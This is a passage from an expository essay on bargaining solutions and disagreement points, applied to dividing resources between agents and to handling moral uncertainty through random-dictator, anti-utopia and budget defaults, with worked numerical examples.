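The exact case also assumes that resources used by one party are useless to the other. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, one agent wants only paperclips and has a two-thirds chance of winning, while another wants only staples and has a one-third chance. If their goals have nothing in common, the first agent gets two thirds of the resources and the second gets one third. But if someone invents a staple with room for paperclips inside, the staple maker can offer to include paperclips in return for more than a third of the resources.

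To put numbers on this, suppose that resources spent on staples also yield half as many paperclips as they would if spent on paperclips directly. If the staple maker gets a share y, its utility is y, and the paperclip maker's is (1 − y) + y/2 = 1 − y/2. If a victorious staple maker would not bother to add paperclips, the fallbacks are 2/3 for the paperclip maker and 1/3 for the staple maker. Nash's solution then maximizes

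$$\left(\tfrac13-\tfrac{y}{2}\right)\left(y-\tfrac13\right)$$

The product is zero at y = 1/3 and y = 2/3, and largest halfway between them, at y = 1/2. The staple maker gets half of the resources even though its chance of winning the lottery is only one-third. The paperclip maker's utility also rises, from 0.67 to 0.75.

All of this leverage comes from assuming that the staple maker would leave the paperclips out if it won. It would do equally well by including them, so its best options are tied. If the default instead follows Soileau's rule that a winner must help the other side when doing so leaves the winner no worse off, the lottery is worth 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6 to the paperclip maker. Dividing the resources two thirds to one third, with paperclips inside the staples, is worth the same. Nothing is left to bargain over, and the shares match the odds again. The rule for breaking ties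 therefore determines who gets a sixth of the resources.

The parties may also want different resources. The essay suggests that a risk-neutral party can treat a chance p of winning as if it owned a miniature future p times the size of the real one. If everything in these miniature futures is equally useful to everyone, the owners have no reason to trade. But they do have a reason if one party needs planets with iron to make steel and another needs the energy of stars to run vast computer simulations.

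Suppose that half of the stock is stars and half is planets. A gets three quarters of its value from stars and one quarter from planets, and B the reverse. The draw is still worth 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B. Nash's solution gives A all the stars and about 47% of the planets, which is worth 0.867 to A. B gets the other 53% of the planets, which is about 27% of the stock and is worth 0.4 to B, twice its fallback. For a stock like this, "a proportional share" is ambiguous because it could mean 20% of each resource, 20% of the total stock or 20% of B's possible utility.

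### The default and the choice of rule

When the frontier is curved, different bargaining rules give different answers. The Center on Long-Term Risk has a numerical example in which deep ecologists, who want to preserve ecosystems as they are, have an 80% chance of winning against animal welfarists, who want to reduce suffering in the wild. Each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0. Some concessions cost the ecologists little. For instance, they may care less about insects than about large animals or the variety of species. If w is the welfarists' utility and e is the ecologists', the frontier is

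$$e=100-\frac{w^2}{100}$$

Raising the welfarists from 0 to 20 lowers the ecologists by only 4 points, but raising them from 80 to 100 lowers the ecologists by 36. The draw is worth 20 to the welfarists and 80 to the ecologists. Nash's solution therefore maximizes (w − 20)(20 − w²/100). This leads to 3w² − 40w − 2000 = 0, which gives the welfarists w = 33.3 and the ecologists e = 88.9. The essay's table uses mostly whole numbers, so it shows the peak at about 34 and 88. The ecologists' 88.9 is the same as A's share in the case where only B was cautious, because the two problems have the same frontier.

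Three other rules are natural to compare:

- The equal-gains rule gives each side the same number of points above its fallback. It has the weakness that the result depends on the utility scales. If the welfarists' scale ran from 0 to 200, the deal would change although nobody's preferences had.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, from 1975, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain while the other side still gets its fallback. The welfarists could rise to 44.7 at most and the ecologists to 96. Each side gets about 55% of its largest possible gain. The rule lets a party's best hope affect the deal even if that outcome is never chosen, which the last of Nash's axioms forbids.
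- Relative utilitarianism rescales each side's utility so that its fallback is 0 and its best acceptable outcome is 1, and then maximizes the sum. Without the rescaling, as *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* points out, a party could change the result just by multiplying its declared utilities by some number.

The table gives the results for the lottery default and for the anti-utopia point, which in this example is 0 for both sides. The first number in each pair is the welfarists' utility.

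| Rule | From the lottery (20, 80) | From the anti-utopia point (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 30.6, 90.6 | 61.8, 61.8 |
| Relative utilitarianism | 32.4, 89.5 | 50.0, 75.0 |
| Nash | 33.3, 88.9 | 57.7, 66.7 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 33.5, 88.8 | 61.8, 61.8 |

With the lottery as the default, the choice of rule changes the welfarists' utility by less than 3 points. Moving the default to the anti-utopia point changes it by 24 points under Nash's solution and by at least 17 under every rule in the table. The default matters more than the rule here, partly because the lottery limits the welfarists' utility to between 20 and 44.7. With the default at zero, the rules can select any point on the frontier, and they give the welfarists between 50 and 61.8.

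The rules also differ on whether a coin toss can be better than all its possible outcomes. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, considers an arbitrator who must give one indivisible item to one of two people. Under Nash's solution, the arbitrator should toss a coin, and the toss is strictly better than giving the item directly to either person. But the toss's expected utility to the arbitrator is the average of the utilities of the two awards, so it can't be higher than both. Peitler therefore requires that any option a rule selects when randomization is impossible remain among the best when randomization becomes possible. Only relative utilitarianism satisfies this requirement together with five other axioms.

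An obvious reply is that the coin is fairer. Peitler answers that people may value being treated equally in public, or may want protection from a biased arbitrator, but that these are separate reasons. To set them aside, we can imagine an unbiased arbitrator tossing the coin in secret. This answer will not persuade someone who thinks a real chance of getting the item matters even if nobody sees the toss.

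Relative utilitarianism is a poor way to get proportional shares. Peitler notes that when two risk-neutral people divide a dollar, it allows every division that wastes nothing, including giving one person the whole dollar. In the example where fighting destroys 20% of the stock, it therefore allows any share for A from 64% to 84%.

Adding weights makes the problem worse. Peitler also characterizes a weighted version, which multiplies each party's rescaled utility by its weight before adding. With weights of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, linear utilities and a default of zero, each unit of the stock adds four times as much to the sum if it goes to A, so A gets everything. With square-root utilities, A gets about 94%. Under Nash's solution, by contrast, each party keeps a share, because leaving B with nothing would reduce the product to zero.

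### Counting the probabilities twice

The probabilities can enter the calculation through the disagreement point or through the weights. In the square-root case, either method gives similar results when used alone.

| Default (A, B) | Weights (A, B) | A's share |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | equal | 50.0% |
| (0.8, 0.2) | equal | 82.0% |
| (0, 0) | 0.8 and 0.2 | 80.0% |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.8 and 0.2 | 90.2% |

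If the default is zero and the weights are the probabilities, A gets exactly 80%. The quantity to maximize, (√x)^0.8 × (√(1 − x))^0.2, is the square root of x^0.8 × (1 − x)^0.2, which is largest at x = 0.8. Any other power between 0 and 1 would give the same answer, provided both parties had the same one. (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove a related result for two moral theories and two options.) This method therefore still gives proportional shares when both parties are equally risk-averse, but not when their risk aversion differs. If A's utility is linear and B's is the square root of its share, A gets 88.9%.

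Using the winning probabilities for both the lottery default and the weights gives A about 90% and cuts B's share to less than half of its chance of winning. This counts A's better odds twice. The default already guarantees A a deal worth at least 0.8, and the weights then give A's gains above that level four times as much influence as B's.

The weights alone also provide much of the protection one might want from the lottery. Suppose the default is worth 0 to both parties, and rescale their utilities so that the weighted Nash agreement is at (1, 1). By the same reasoning as in Nash's proof, every available point satisfies p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ ≤ 1, so party i can get at most 1/p_i. A chance p_i of getting this is worth at most 1, which is what the agreement gives. So if losing the lottery is worth 0 to each party, the weighted solution leaves neither party worse off than the lottery would.

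Rachmilevitch (2014), in *Randomized dictatorship and the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution*, reports that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, like Nash's, is better for the parties than tossing a fair coin to decide who dictates the outcome. These guarantees can fail for a party that partly likes what its rival would do, as in De Clippel's example. Such a party has a reason to want the lottery as the default even when the rule has weights.

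Using the probabilities twice, in the lottery default and in the weights, can still give proportional shares. When fighting destroyed a fifth of the stock and utilities were linear, the result was exactly 80/20, because the fallbacks were proportional to the odds and the weights divided the saving in the same proportion. With curved frontiers, the distortion can be large. In the ecologists' example, adding the weights to the lottery default lowers the welfarists' utility from 33.3 to 26.2.

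In that example, the weights with a default of zero give 33.3, the same as the lottery default without weights. The match is a coincidence of the 80/20 odds. With even odds, the lottery default would give the welfarists 60.8 and the weights would give them 57.7.

For a contest that could actually happen, the odds should set the disagreement point, because they determine what each side can expect without a deal. Using them as bargaining weights too requires a further reason, such as preventing parties from gaining by splitting up. For moral theories there is no contest to predict, and using the credences only as weights seems simpler. This gives proportional shares when the theories' utilities are linear or equally curved, and it doesn't depend on how finely one divides the theories.

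### When parties can pay each other

In all these examples, the parties have only the stock to divide. If they can also pay each other, Nash's solution can give a party more than it would get if it made the choice alone. Babaioff and Feige study groups that must choose one option and can then compensate each other, such as students assigning the bedrooms in a shared flat. In one of their examples, two agents choose between an option worth 24 to the first and 0 to the second, and another worth 0 to the first and 4 to the second. A fair draw over who chooses is worth 12 to the first agent and 2 to the second.

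The agents do best together if they take the first option and share its value of 24, which is 10 more than the draw is worth to them in total. Nash's solution splits the extra 10 equally, so they end up with 17 and 7. The second agent receives 7 even though its favourite option is worth only 4 to it.

Babaioff and Feige consider this unfair. They think a payment should compensate an agent for not getting its preferred option, and see no reason to pay the second agent more than that option was worth. They therefore require that no agent or group receive more than its best option would give it. Their rule raises everyone's gains equally until someone reaches a limit, then continues with the others. Here it gives the agents 20 and 4. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which never gives an individual more than its best option, gives about 20.6 and 3.4.

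However, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can break the condition for groups. In another example, one pair of agents wants entirely different items from a second pair, so the two pairs have nothing to negotiate about. The first pair can get at most 16 from its items and the second at most 24. When applied to all four agents at once, the solution gives the first pair 17 and the second 23, so the second pair pays the first for no apparent reason.

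The odds affect how serious the problem is. If the first agent had an 80% chance of choosing and the second had 20%, the draw would be worth 19.2 to the first and 0.8 to the second, and Nash's solution would give them 21.2 and 2.8. The second agent gets more than its best option only if its chance of choosing is above about 29%. But even at 20% it receives 3.5 times what the draw is worth to it, because if it won the draw, it would choose an option worth 4 in total instead of 24, and the first agent gives up some value to avoid that loss.

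## Random dictators among moral theories

Moral theories can't compensate each other with money, and no contest will ever decide which of them controls a person's actions, but the person still has to act. The standard book *Moral Uncertainty* opens with Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows what the money would do in either case but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she doesn't know whether she may go out to eat.

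### Two standard answers

The most popular answer copies the usual treatment of ordinary risk. On each theory, each option has a choiceworthiness, a number for how strongly the theory favours it. The person multiplies each number by their credence in the theory, adds up the results and takes the option with the highest total:

$$\max_a\;\sum_i p_i\,u_i(a)$$

Philosophers call this maximizing expected choiceworthiness. Suppose a person has 60% credence that eating meat is fine and 40% credence that it is as wrong as cannibalism, and likes meat only slightly more than vegetarian food. Let abstaining score 0 on both views, and let eating meat score 1 on the permissive view and −1,000 on the strict one. The expected score for eating meat is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1,000) = −399.4, which is below 0, so the person should abstain.

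That conclusion depends on the figure of −1,000, which is hard to defend. Justifying it requires comparing a unit of wrongness on one theory with a unit on another, and many philosophers doubt that there is any fact about how they compare. Structural versions of the rule avoid this problem by rescaling the theories so that they all have the same spread, for instance the same distance between the best and worst options.

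The other standard answer, called "my favourite theory", is to follow the theory one has the most credence in. It doesn't require comparing the theories' units, but it lets the person eat meat however terrible that would be on the strict view. Its answer also depends on how one counts theories. If the permissive view is split into two versions with 30% credence each, the strict view becomes the favourite and the person has to abstain, even though they are just as confident that eating meat is fine.

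### Theories as bargainers

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat the theories as parties to a negotiation. Their model has a list of theories, a set of options that includes lotteries, the choiceworthiness of each option on each theory, the person's credences in the theories, and a disagreement point. They apply the weighted Nash solution, with the credences as weights. A theory "accepts" a deal if the deal scores at least as high on that theory as the disagreement point does.

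Taking logarithms makes the rule easier to compare with its main rival:

$$\max_a\;\sum_i p_i\,\log\bigl(u_i(a)-d_i\bigr)$$

The person therefore maximizes the expected logarithm of the gain over the default, whereas the rival rule maximizes expected choiceworthiness. Doubling the unit of one theory's scale adds the same constant to every option's total, which leaves the ranking unchanged, so nobody has to compare units across theories. A logarithm rises more slowly as the gain grows, so a huge gain on one theory does little to make up for a tiny gain on another, and the method tends to favor options that do tolerably well on every theory.

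The price is the extra term dᵢ. Expected choiceworthiness needs no default, and this rule can't do without one.

### Three candidates for the default

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three disagreement points. The anti-utopia point gives every theory its worst score, either among all the options or only those on the Pareto frontier. The random dictator point is the lottery default already described, with the person's credences as the probabilities. An outside default does not depend on the range of options, and is something such as doing nothing or doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds.

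Each candidate disagreement point corresponds to a different account of what happens if talks fail: everyone ends up as badly off as possible, chance decides, or the person does nothing. Because there is no actual negotiation that could fail, no fact makes any one of these accounts true, and a disagreement point should be judged mainly by the advice it produces.

The well-known parliamentary model of moral uncertainty supports using the random dictator as the disagreement point. Bostrom (2009) proposed that a person imagine a parliament to which each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain over various issues and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. In a further part of the proposal, quoted in the forum thread *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, the delegates believe that each action's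 chance of adoption equals its share of the votes, though in fact the action with the most votes always wins. If the delegates reached no bargain, they would vote for their own favourites and so expect the random dictator draw. One participant in the thread therefore calls the draw a fairly natural disagreement point, since it is the outcome with no trade.

This support is weaker than it looks, because the delegates' belief in a lottery is false. Bostrom stipulated it to stop a majority from having absolute power. If bargaining in his parliament broke down, the largest group's favourite would win, much as under "my favourite theory". *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty* instead recommends proportional chances voting, in which a lottery really does decide the vote.

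### With only two options

The simplest case has two theories, T₁ and T₂, and two basic options, a₁ and a₂. T₁ ranks a₁ higher, and T₂ ranks a₂ higher. The person may also choose between the options by lottery. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show in their Proposition 1 that if the default is the anti-utopia point, the weighted Nash solution is the random dictator point.

To see why, put each theory's worse option at 0 and its better one at 1. A lottery that gives a₁ a chance λ is then worth λ on T₁ and 1 − λ on T₂, and the quantity to maximize is

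$$p_1\log\lambda+p_2\log(1-\lambda)$$

Its slope is p₁/λ − p₂/(1 − λ), which is positive when λ is below p₁ and negative when λ is above it. The maximum is therefore at λ = p₁, so T₁'s favourite goes ahead with probability p₁ and T₂'s with probability p₂.

With two options, using the random dictator point as the default gives the same result, so there is no need to choose between these two defaults. The point already lies on the line between the two options, and any move along that line makes one theory worse off, so the lottery is the only outcome both theories accept.

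An outside default can give a very different answer. Proposition 3 covers other positions of the default. Extend the line through the two options, or trim it, so that it ends at the points where one theory gains nothing over the default. Find the random dictator point of this new line. If it lies between the two real options, it is the solution, and if not, the nearer option is. (The proof needs only the slope above, since the product keeps rising as one approaches the maximum from either side.) On the scales from 0 to 1, the chance of a₁ is

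$$\lambda=d_1+p_1\,(1-d_1-d_2)$$

with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. Suppose T₁ has 80% credence, and doing nothing is as bad as a₂ on T₁ but halfway between the two options on T₂. Then d = (0, 0.5), and λ is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A theory with 80% credence gets its way only 40% of the time, because doing nothing is a much better fallback for the other theory.

With the anti-utopia or random dictator default, the outcome doesn't depend on how much is at stake on one theory compared with the other. The forum thread raises this as a worry about parliaments in general. If theory 2 is slightly more probable and ranks A a tiny bit above B, while A is vastly worse on theory 1, the parliament would seem to choose A. Bargaining from either default does only a little better, since it still gives A a chance slightly above one half. In the meat example, either default implies that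 the person should draw lots and eat meat with probability 60%, which would satisfy few people who take the strict view seriously.

### When a compromise is available

Adding a third option can make the size of the stakes matter again. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, two options score (1, 0) and (0, 1) on the two theories, and a third scores (0.7, 0.7). With the anti-utopia default, the third option wins outright whenever the credence in T₁ is between 0.3 and 0.7.

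The random dictator default favours the compromise less, because the lottery already gives the more probable theory a lot and a compromise has to give it more. If the credences are kept as weights, which counts them twice, the compromise wins outright only when the credence in T₁ is between about 0.44 and 0.56. With equal weights, the range is 0.42 to 0.58. Outside the relevant range, the solution mixes the compromise with the more probable theory's preferred option. For instance, with credences as weights and a 70% credence in T₁, the person should take the compromise with probability 60% and T₁'s preferred option with probability 40%.

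A strength of the random dictator default is that adding an option no view ranks first doesn't change it. In Abdullah's grant programme, from the first section, the options are scored by all-species utilitarianism and humans-only utilitarianism, in that order. Cash transfers score (10, 10), vegan leaflets (20, 0), disease eradication (15, 9) and the migraine study on rats (−50, 0). At equal credence, the draw is between leaflets and cash transfers, so the random dictator point is (15, 5). Neither view ranks the migraine study first, so the point is the same with or without it.

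The anti-utopia point over all options does move, from (10, 0) to (−50, 0), and this changes what Abdullah should fund. The last two columns of the table give the Nash solution at equal credence.

| Default | Without the migraine study | With the migraine study |
|---|---|---|
| Worst scores among all options | Disease eradication | Cash transfers |
| Worst scores on the Pareto frontier | Disease eradication | Disease eradication |
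| Random dictator | 78% eradication, 22% leaflets | 78% eradication, 22% leaflets |
| Making no grant, scored (0, 0) | Disease eradication | Disease eradication |

In the top row, Abdullah's grant switches from eradication to cash because of a proposal he would never fund. Measured from −50, eradication's 5-point lead over cash on the all-species view is proportionally small, so its 1-point deficit on the other view outweighs it. Expected choiceworthiness gives the same switch if Abdullah equalizes the ranges of the two views over all four proposals. Neither method gives the switch if he considers only the proposals on the frontier, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the two methods roughly even on this count.

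However, some unused options can still change the outcome when the random dictator point is the default. Suppose someone proposes shutting down a region's farms, which scores 21 on the all-species view and −100 on the humans-only view. This becomes the all-species favourite, and the default drops to (15.5, −45). The Nash solution, previously worth about (16.1, 7), is now to fund leaflets for certain, at (20, 0). Abdullah doesn't shut down any farms, but the draw is now so bad for the humans-only view that the Nash solution gives it much worse terms.

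### One large decision or several small ones

In another of their examples, Jenny has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She has 50% credence in total utilitarianism, which slightly favours killing the one person and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. She has 50% credence in common-sense morality, which strongly opposes killing and slightly favours helping homeless people. The scores are as follows, with utilitarianism first.

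| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Give to reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Give to homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

The random dictator point is halfway between (10, −10) and (−10, 10), which is (0, 0). With this as the disagreement point, the Nash solution is to let two die and give to reduce extinction risk, at (9, 9). Each theory gets its way on the issue it considers more important. The anti-utopia point on the frontier, at (−10, −10), gives the same result.

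If Jenny takes the decisions one at a time, each has only two options, so Proposition 1 applies. She should toss a fair coin for the killing and another for the donation. Each of the four combinations then has a one-quarter chance. One of them, killing someone and giving to the homeless, is bad on both theories. The expected scores are (0, 0), the same as the default that bargaining was meant to improve on.

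Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this as a serious problem. Nobody can bargain over a whole life's decisions at once, and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary. They add that expected choiceworthiness has no directly analogous problem as long as the theories treat the issues as separable. On the scores above, killing gains 1 point on utilitarianism and loses 19 on common sense, so Jenny shouldn't kill, and by the same kind of calculation she should give her money to the extinction charity.

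The contrast is less sharp for the structural versions of that rule, which are bargaining's closest rivals. If Jenny equalizes the ranges separately for each decision, the 1 point and the 19 points become equally large, and she gets a tie both times. To avoid this, she has to fix the scales once, over a wide set of options. A bargainer could do something similar by having the delegates negotiate behind a veil of ignorance about which decisions will come up, as suggested in the forum thread. Jenny would then settle on a policy of following common sense about killing and utilitarianism about donations, and apply it case by case. This reduces the difficulty but doesn't remove it, because she would still need some idea of which decisions are likely.

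### When a theory with little credence dictates the choice

Heiyau is almost sure that insects are not sentient. But about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, more than a billion for every human, so even a very small credence that they can suffer makes the expected stakes very large. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness can therefore lead her to devote almost all her time and money to a project she thinks is almost certainly worthless. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take no position on whether it is a fault, because Nick Beckstead has argued that any decision theory that avoids it will be too timid about tiny probabilities of enormous gains.

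Bargaining is more resistant, but not immune. Let a₁ be the ordinary option and a₂ the one that the improbable theory T₂ favours. With these two options, the solution is a₂ for certain if

$$\frac{p_2}{p_1}>\frac{u_1(a_1)-u_1(a_2)}{u_1(a_2)-u_1(d)}\cdot\frac{u_2(a_2)-u_2(d)}{u_2(a_2)-u_2(a_1)}$$

This applies when a₂ is better than the default on T₁. Suppose T₂ has 1% credence and the default is exactly as bad as a₁ on T₂, so the second fraction on the right is 1. Then T₂ dictates the choice if, on T₁, a₂ beats the default by more than 99 times as much as a₁ beats a₂.

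An outside default could meet this condition. Suppose Heiyau can either live an ordinary life or work on the insect project while her family gets by on little. If the default is that she does nothing at all, her family might starve, which would be a disaster on common-sense morality. On the view that insects matter, doing nothing is no worse than an ordinary life. Common-sense morality then has much to lose from disagreement and the insect view has nothing, so the insect view could get its preferred outcome despite having only 1% credence.

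The random dictator default blocks this when there are two options. On a scale where a₂ is 0 and a₁ is 1, the draw is worth 0.99 on common sense, so common sense rejects a₂ and the only acceptable outcome is the draw itself. The insect project gets a 1% chance. (The inequality doesn't apply here, because a₂ is worse than the default on T₁. If one puts the random dictator point in anyway, the right-hand side comes to −1 and the inequality holds for any credences at all.)

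With three options, the protection can fail in the same way as in Abdullah's case. Suppose an ordinary life scores 1 on common sense and 0 on the insect view, while the insect project scores 0 on common sense and 0.9 on the insect view. A third option, sabotaging pesticide factories and causing a famine, scores −1,000 on common sense and 1 on the insect view. The sabotage has a 1% chance in the draw, which lowers the common-sense fallback from 0.99 to about −9. With the credences as weights, the insect project then gets about an 11% chance. If the sabotage scores −10,000 on common sense, the project is certain to go ahead.

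The anti-utopia default is worse still. It makes the project certain even at −1,000, because it doesn't discount the threatening option by its 1% probability as the random dictator default does. This counts in favour of the random dictator, but a theory whose favourite option is horrible enough can still get far more than its credence would suggest.

### Splitting a budget or tossing a coin

James wants to divide a charitable budget between fighting poverty and helping animals. He knows what the money would achieve, but he is unsure how to weigh the two kinds of good. Many donors in his position are strongly inclined to split the money. "My favourite theory" can't justify a split, and neither can expected choiceworthiness if the value of each cause is linear in the money it gets. In that case, expected choiceworthiness is maximised by giving everything to one cause, unless the two causes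 tie, in which case every division is equally good. Bargaining from the anti-utopia point recommends a split in proportion to his credences.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's doubt about indifference applies to this apparent success too. The random dictator default is a weighted coin toss for the whole budget. With linear values, the method is indifferent between that toss and splitting the budget 60/40, but James probably isn't.

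They illustrate the point with two acts and two equally likely states of the world. Act a scores (2, 1) in one state and (1, 2) in the other, and act b scores (2, 1) in both. With equal credence in the two theories and a default of (0, 0), the weighted product is 1.5 for a and about 1.41 for b, so bargaining selects a. Yet in each state, a serves one theory at the expense of the other, just as b does. It is safer only in that nobody knows beforehand which theory will lose out.

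One reply is that the moral theories may be averse to risk. The split is then better than the coin, as it was for the parties with square-root utilities. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses a similar donor and stipulates that a risky donation is no better, on either theory, than a guaranteed one of the same expected size. The guaranteed donation could then be better or just as good, so the stipulation doesn't rule out the strictly linear case.

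Another reply, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise themselves, is that if everyone did the same, the overall split would closely match the odds. If 10,000 donors with equal budgets each toss a coin weighted 60/40 towards poverty, poverty will almost certainly receive between 58% and 62% of the total. They answer that this uses a solution to moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem, and that it is better to settle the moral question first. The reply also doesn't help a donor who supplies most of a cause's money.

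A defender could also say that indifference is not a recommendation, so James is free to break the tie in favour of splitting. But if splitting costs even a dollar more in fees, the tie disappears and James should toss the coin, according to the method. The best defence is probably that expected choiceworthiness also ranks the coin and the split equally when values are linear, so the objection doesn't show that expected choiceworthiness handles risk better. The objection does show that bargaining can't fully explain why people want to split. Someone who trusts that wish may do better to give each theory a share of the money, as *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant 2025) in effect proposes.

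In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively ranked bargaining below at least one version of expected choiceworthiness for two reasons, the coin toss and the problem of small decisions. They kept that verdict in the abstract of their 2023 working paper. In the 2024 journal version, they present bargaining theory as a way of making Bostrom's parliament precise, and leave open whether it is superior to expected choiceworthiness. The later verdict seems better, because a structural version of expected choiceworthiness shares part of each problem.

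### A parliament in software

Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* lets users try these methods on a charitable budget. Users choose worldviews, give each one delegates in proportion to their credence in it, and pick a procedure. The team filled one parliament with views roughly matching a 2019 survey of effective altruists, two thirds of them utilitarian. "My favourite theory" favoured projects against global catastrophes, and expected choiceworthiness divided the money between shrimp welfare and AI projects. Nash bargaining spread the money much more widely.

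The tool's version of bargaining is closely related to the random dictator. In *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues explain that each worldview first gets a share of the budget in proportion to its delegates, and the worldviews then look for allocations that improve on this starting point. Without diminishing returns, the value of an allocation is the sum of the projects' scores, each weighted by its share of the money, which is the formula for the random dictator point with shares of money in place of probabilities. Consistent with this, Rethink Priorities reports that bargaining and simply spending the separate shares give very similar results.

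In a forum discussion of John's *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (2025), one of the builders said that the results of Nash bargaining were very sensitive to the default, and that any worldview content with the default gained disproportionate power. In the builder's example, one worldview cares about suffering everywhere and another cares only about its own locality. Measured from the status quo, option A is worth 2 to the first and 10 to the second, and option B is worth 4 and 6. Nash bargaining picks the option with the larger product, which is B, with 24 against 20. Measured from the worst possible outcome, A is worth 10,002 and 12, and B is worth 10,004 and 8, so A has the larger product, about 120,000 against 80,000.

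If lotteries between A and B are allowed, the random dictator can be compared with the other two defaults. All three sound reasonable, but they lead to different decisions. At equal credence, Proposition 3 gives B a 75% chance when the default is the status quo and no chance when it is the worst outcome. With the random dictator as the default, B's chance is 50%.

When the default was for each worldview to spend its own share of the budget, the team often found no compromise to make. Most worldviews had a project that suited them well, so spending their own share was better by their standards than any change to the allocation. Using a neutral zero as the default did produce compromises, but many worldviews would have done better with their own share of the budget.

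## Giving each moral theory a budget instead of a chance

Rethink Priorities' tool used the main alternative to a lottery default, which is to let each worldview fall back on its own share of the money. A theory with 80% credence controls 80% of the person's resources for certain, instead of having an 80% chance of controlling all of them. If bargaining produces no better arrangement, each share goes to whatever its theory recommends.

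The idea appeals to many donors. In a case that Kaczmarek and colleagues call Torn Up, Jane is about to give away her fortune but is undecided between a moral theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. The researchers think she should divide the money according to her credences. More generally, someone with x% credence in a theory should use x% of their resources as it recommends, a principle they call Proportionality. They note that the donors behind the grantmaker Open Philanthropy have promised billions of dollars in apparent agreement with it. They admit that Torn Up is a favourable case, because the pills and the soup kitchens don't interfere with each other and the donation is unusually important on both theories.

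### From a metaphor to a model

In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) divides a person into imaginary sub-agents. Each is certain of one moral theory and owns a share of the person's money and time equal to the person's credence in that theory. If the sub-agents want the same thing, they all contribute to it. If their aims are unrelated, each spends its own share. If their aims conflict, they look for a trade. Plant relies on everyday intuitions about bargaining to say what that trade would be.

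Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, also from 2022, treats the sub-agents as owners in a market, who can spend what they own in any way open to the person or make contracts with one another. In 2025 Kaczmarek and colleagues combined this approach with Nash's solution. Their method first gives each theory its share of the resources. The disagreement point is how good the result would be, on each theory, if every sub-agent spent its share as its own theory recommends. If some other use of the pooled resources is better on every theory, Nash's solution determines the deal. Otherwise, the person spends the shares separately. The solution is unweighted, so the credences count only once, through the shares.

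The two defaults are easiest to compare side by side. Let a_j mean spending everything on theory j's favourite use.

$$\text{Lottery: } d_i=\sum_j p_j\,u_i(a_j)\qquad\qquad \text{Budget: } d_i=u_i\Bigl(\sum_j p_j\,a_j\Bigr)$$

The lottery formula averages the values of spending all the money on each theory's favourite use. The budget formula gives the value of splitting the money, with a fraction p_j going to each favourite. The results are equal when value is proportional to money spent, but differ when a mixture of uses is worth more or less than the average of its parts.

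### Dividing a donation

With square-root utilities, each side values a guaranteed share of the money more than the same percentage chance of getting all of it. The lottery default gave A about 82%. The budget default gives exactly 80/20, because the money is already divided that way without a deal and any change would take money from one side.

This remains true if only one theory is averse to risk. Lloyd describes a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours fighting climate change. Suppose the health theory has square-root utility and the climate theory has linear utility. On the health theory, a guaranteed 36% of the money is as good as the lottery. With the lottery as the default, the weighted Nash solution gives the health theory about half. With the budget as the default, it keeps 60%. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk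 should affect how much it gets. Under the budget default it doesn't, because that default involves no risk.

Risk-seeking theories, which Lloyd's example rules out, are an exception. If each theory's utility is the square of its share, the 80/20 division is worth 0.64 to one and 0.04 to the other, while the draw is worth 0.8 and 0.2. Both theories would trade their budgets for the draw, and Nash's solution gives them exactly 80/20 odds.

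Giving each theory a budget only partly resolves Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's complaint about donors who toss a coin. When values are linear, the theories gain nothing by replacing the division with a weighted coin toss, so they make no contract and the donor splits the money. But if splitting carried any extra fee, both theories would prefer the toss, so someone who finds the toss unacceptable needs a further reason to rule it out.

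A clearer advantage is that the budget can give a definite fallback to theories that don't use expected utility. A maximin theory, for example, can assign a value to a guaranteed share without evaluating a lottery. Lloyd also replaces Nash's solution with a rule that needs only rankings. The rule considers the efficient outcomes that every theory ranks at least as high as the default. Under each theory, an outcome's score is the fraction of these outcomes that the theory ranks no higher, and the rule picks the outcome whose lowest score is highest. Suppose three outcomes qualify, and three theories rank them, from best to worst, XYZ, ZYX and YXZ. Y scores at least two thirds under every theory, while X and Z each score one third under at least one theory, so the rule picks Y. With divisible resources, the fractions depend on the unit of measurement, so Lloyd has to assume that some units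 are privileged (hours, for example, over hours squared).

Ties between options can still leave the default unsettled. Suppose George splits his credence between a theory that requires him to give his savings to a malaria charity and common-sense morality, which permits him to give the money or buy a car. The demanding theory's fallback depends on how the common-sense sub-agent uses its share, and that sub-agent is indifferent between the two. Kaczmarek and colleagues count both uses as appropriate, which gives George some freedom but doesn't settle the default.

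### When the shares interfere with each other

In Mining Safari, a case from the same paper, water is about to flood two mineshafts, with 10 giraffes in Shaft A and 20 canaries in Shaft B. You can use your bricks to block one shaft and save the animals in it, or block neither and save some of each. If you split the bricks evenly, debris washes into both shafts and every animal dies. You give equal credence to Peter Singer's view that a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's and Shelly Kagan's view that it counts a quarter as much.

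| | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block Shaft A | 10 | 10 |
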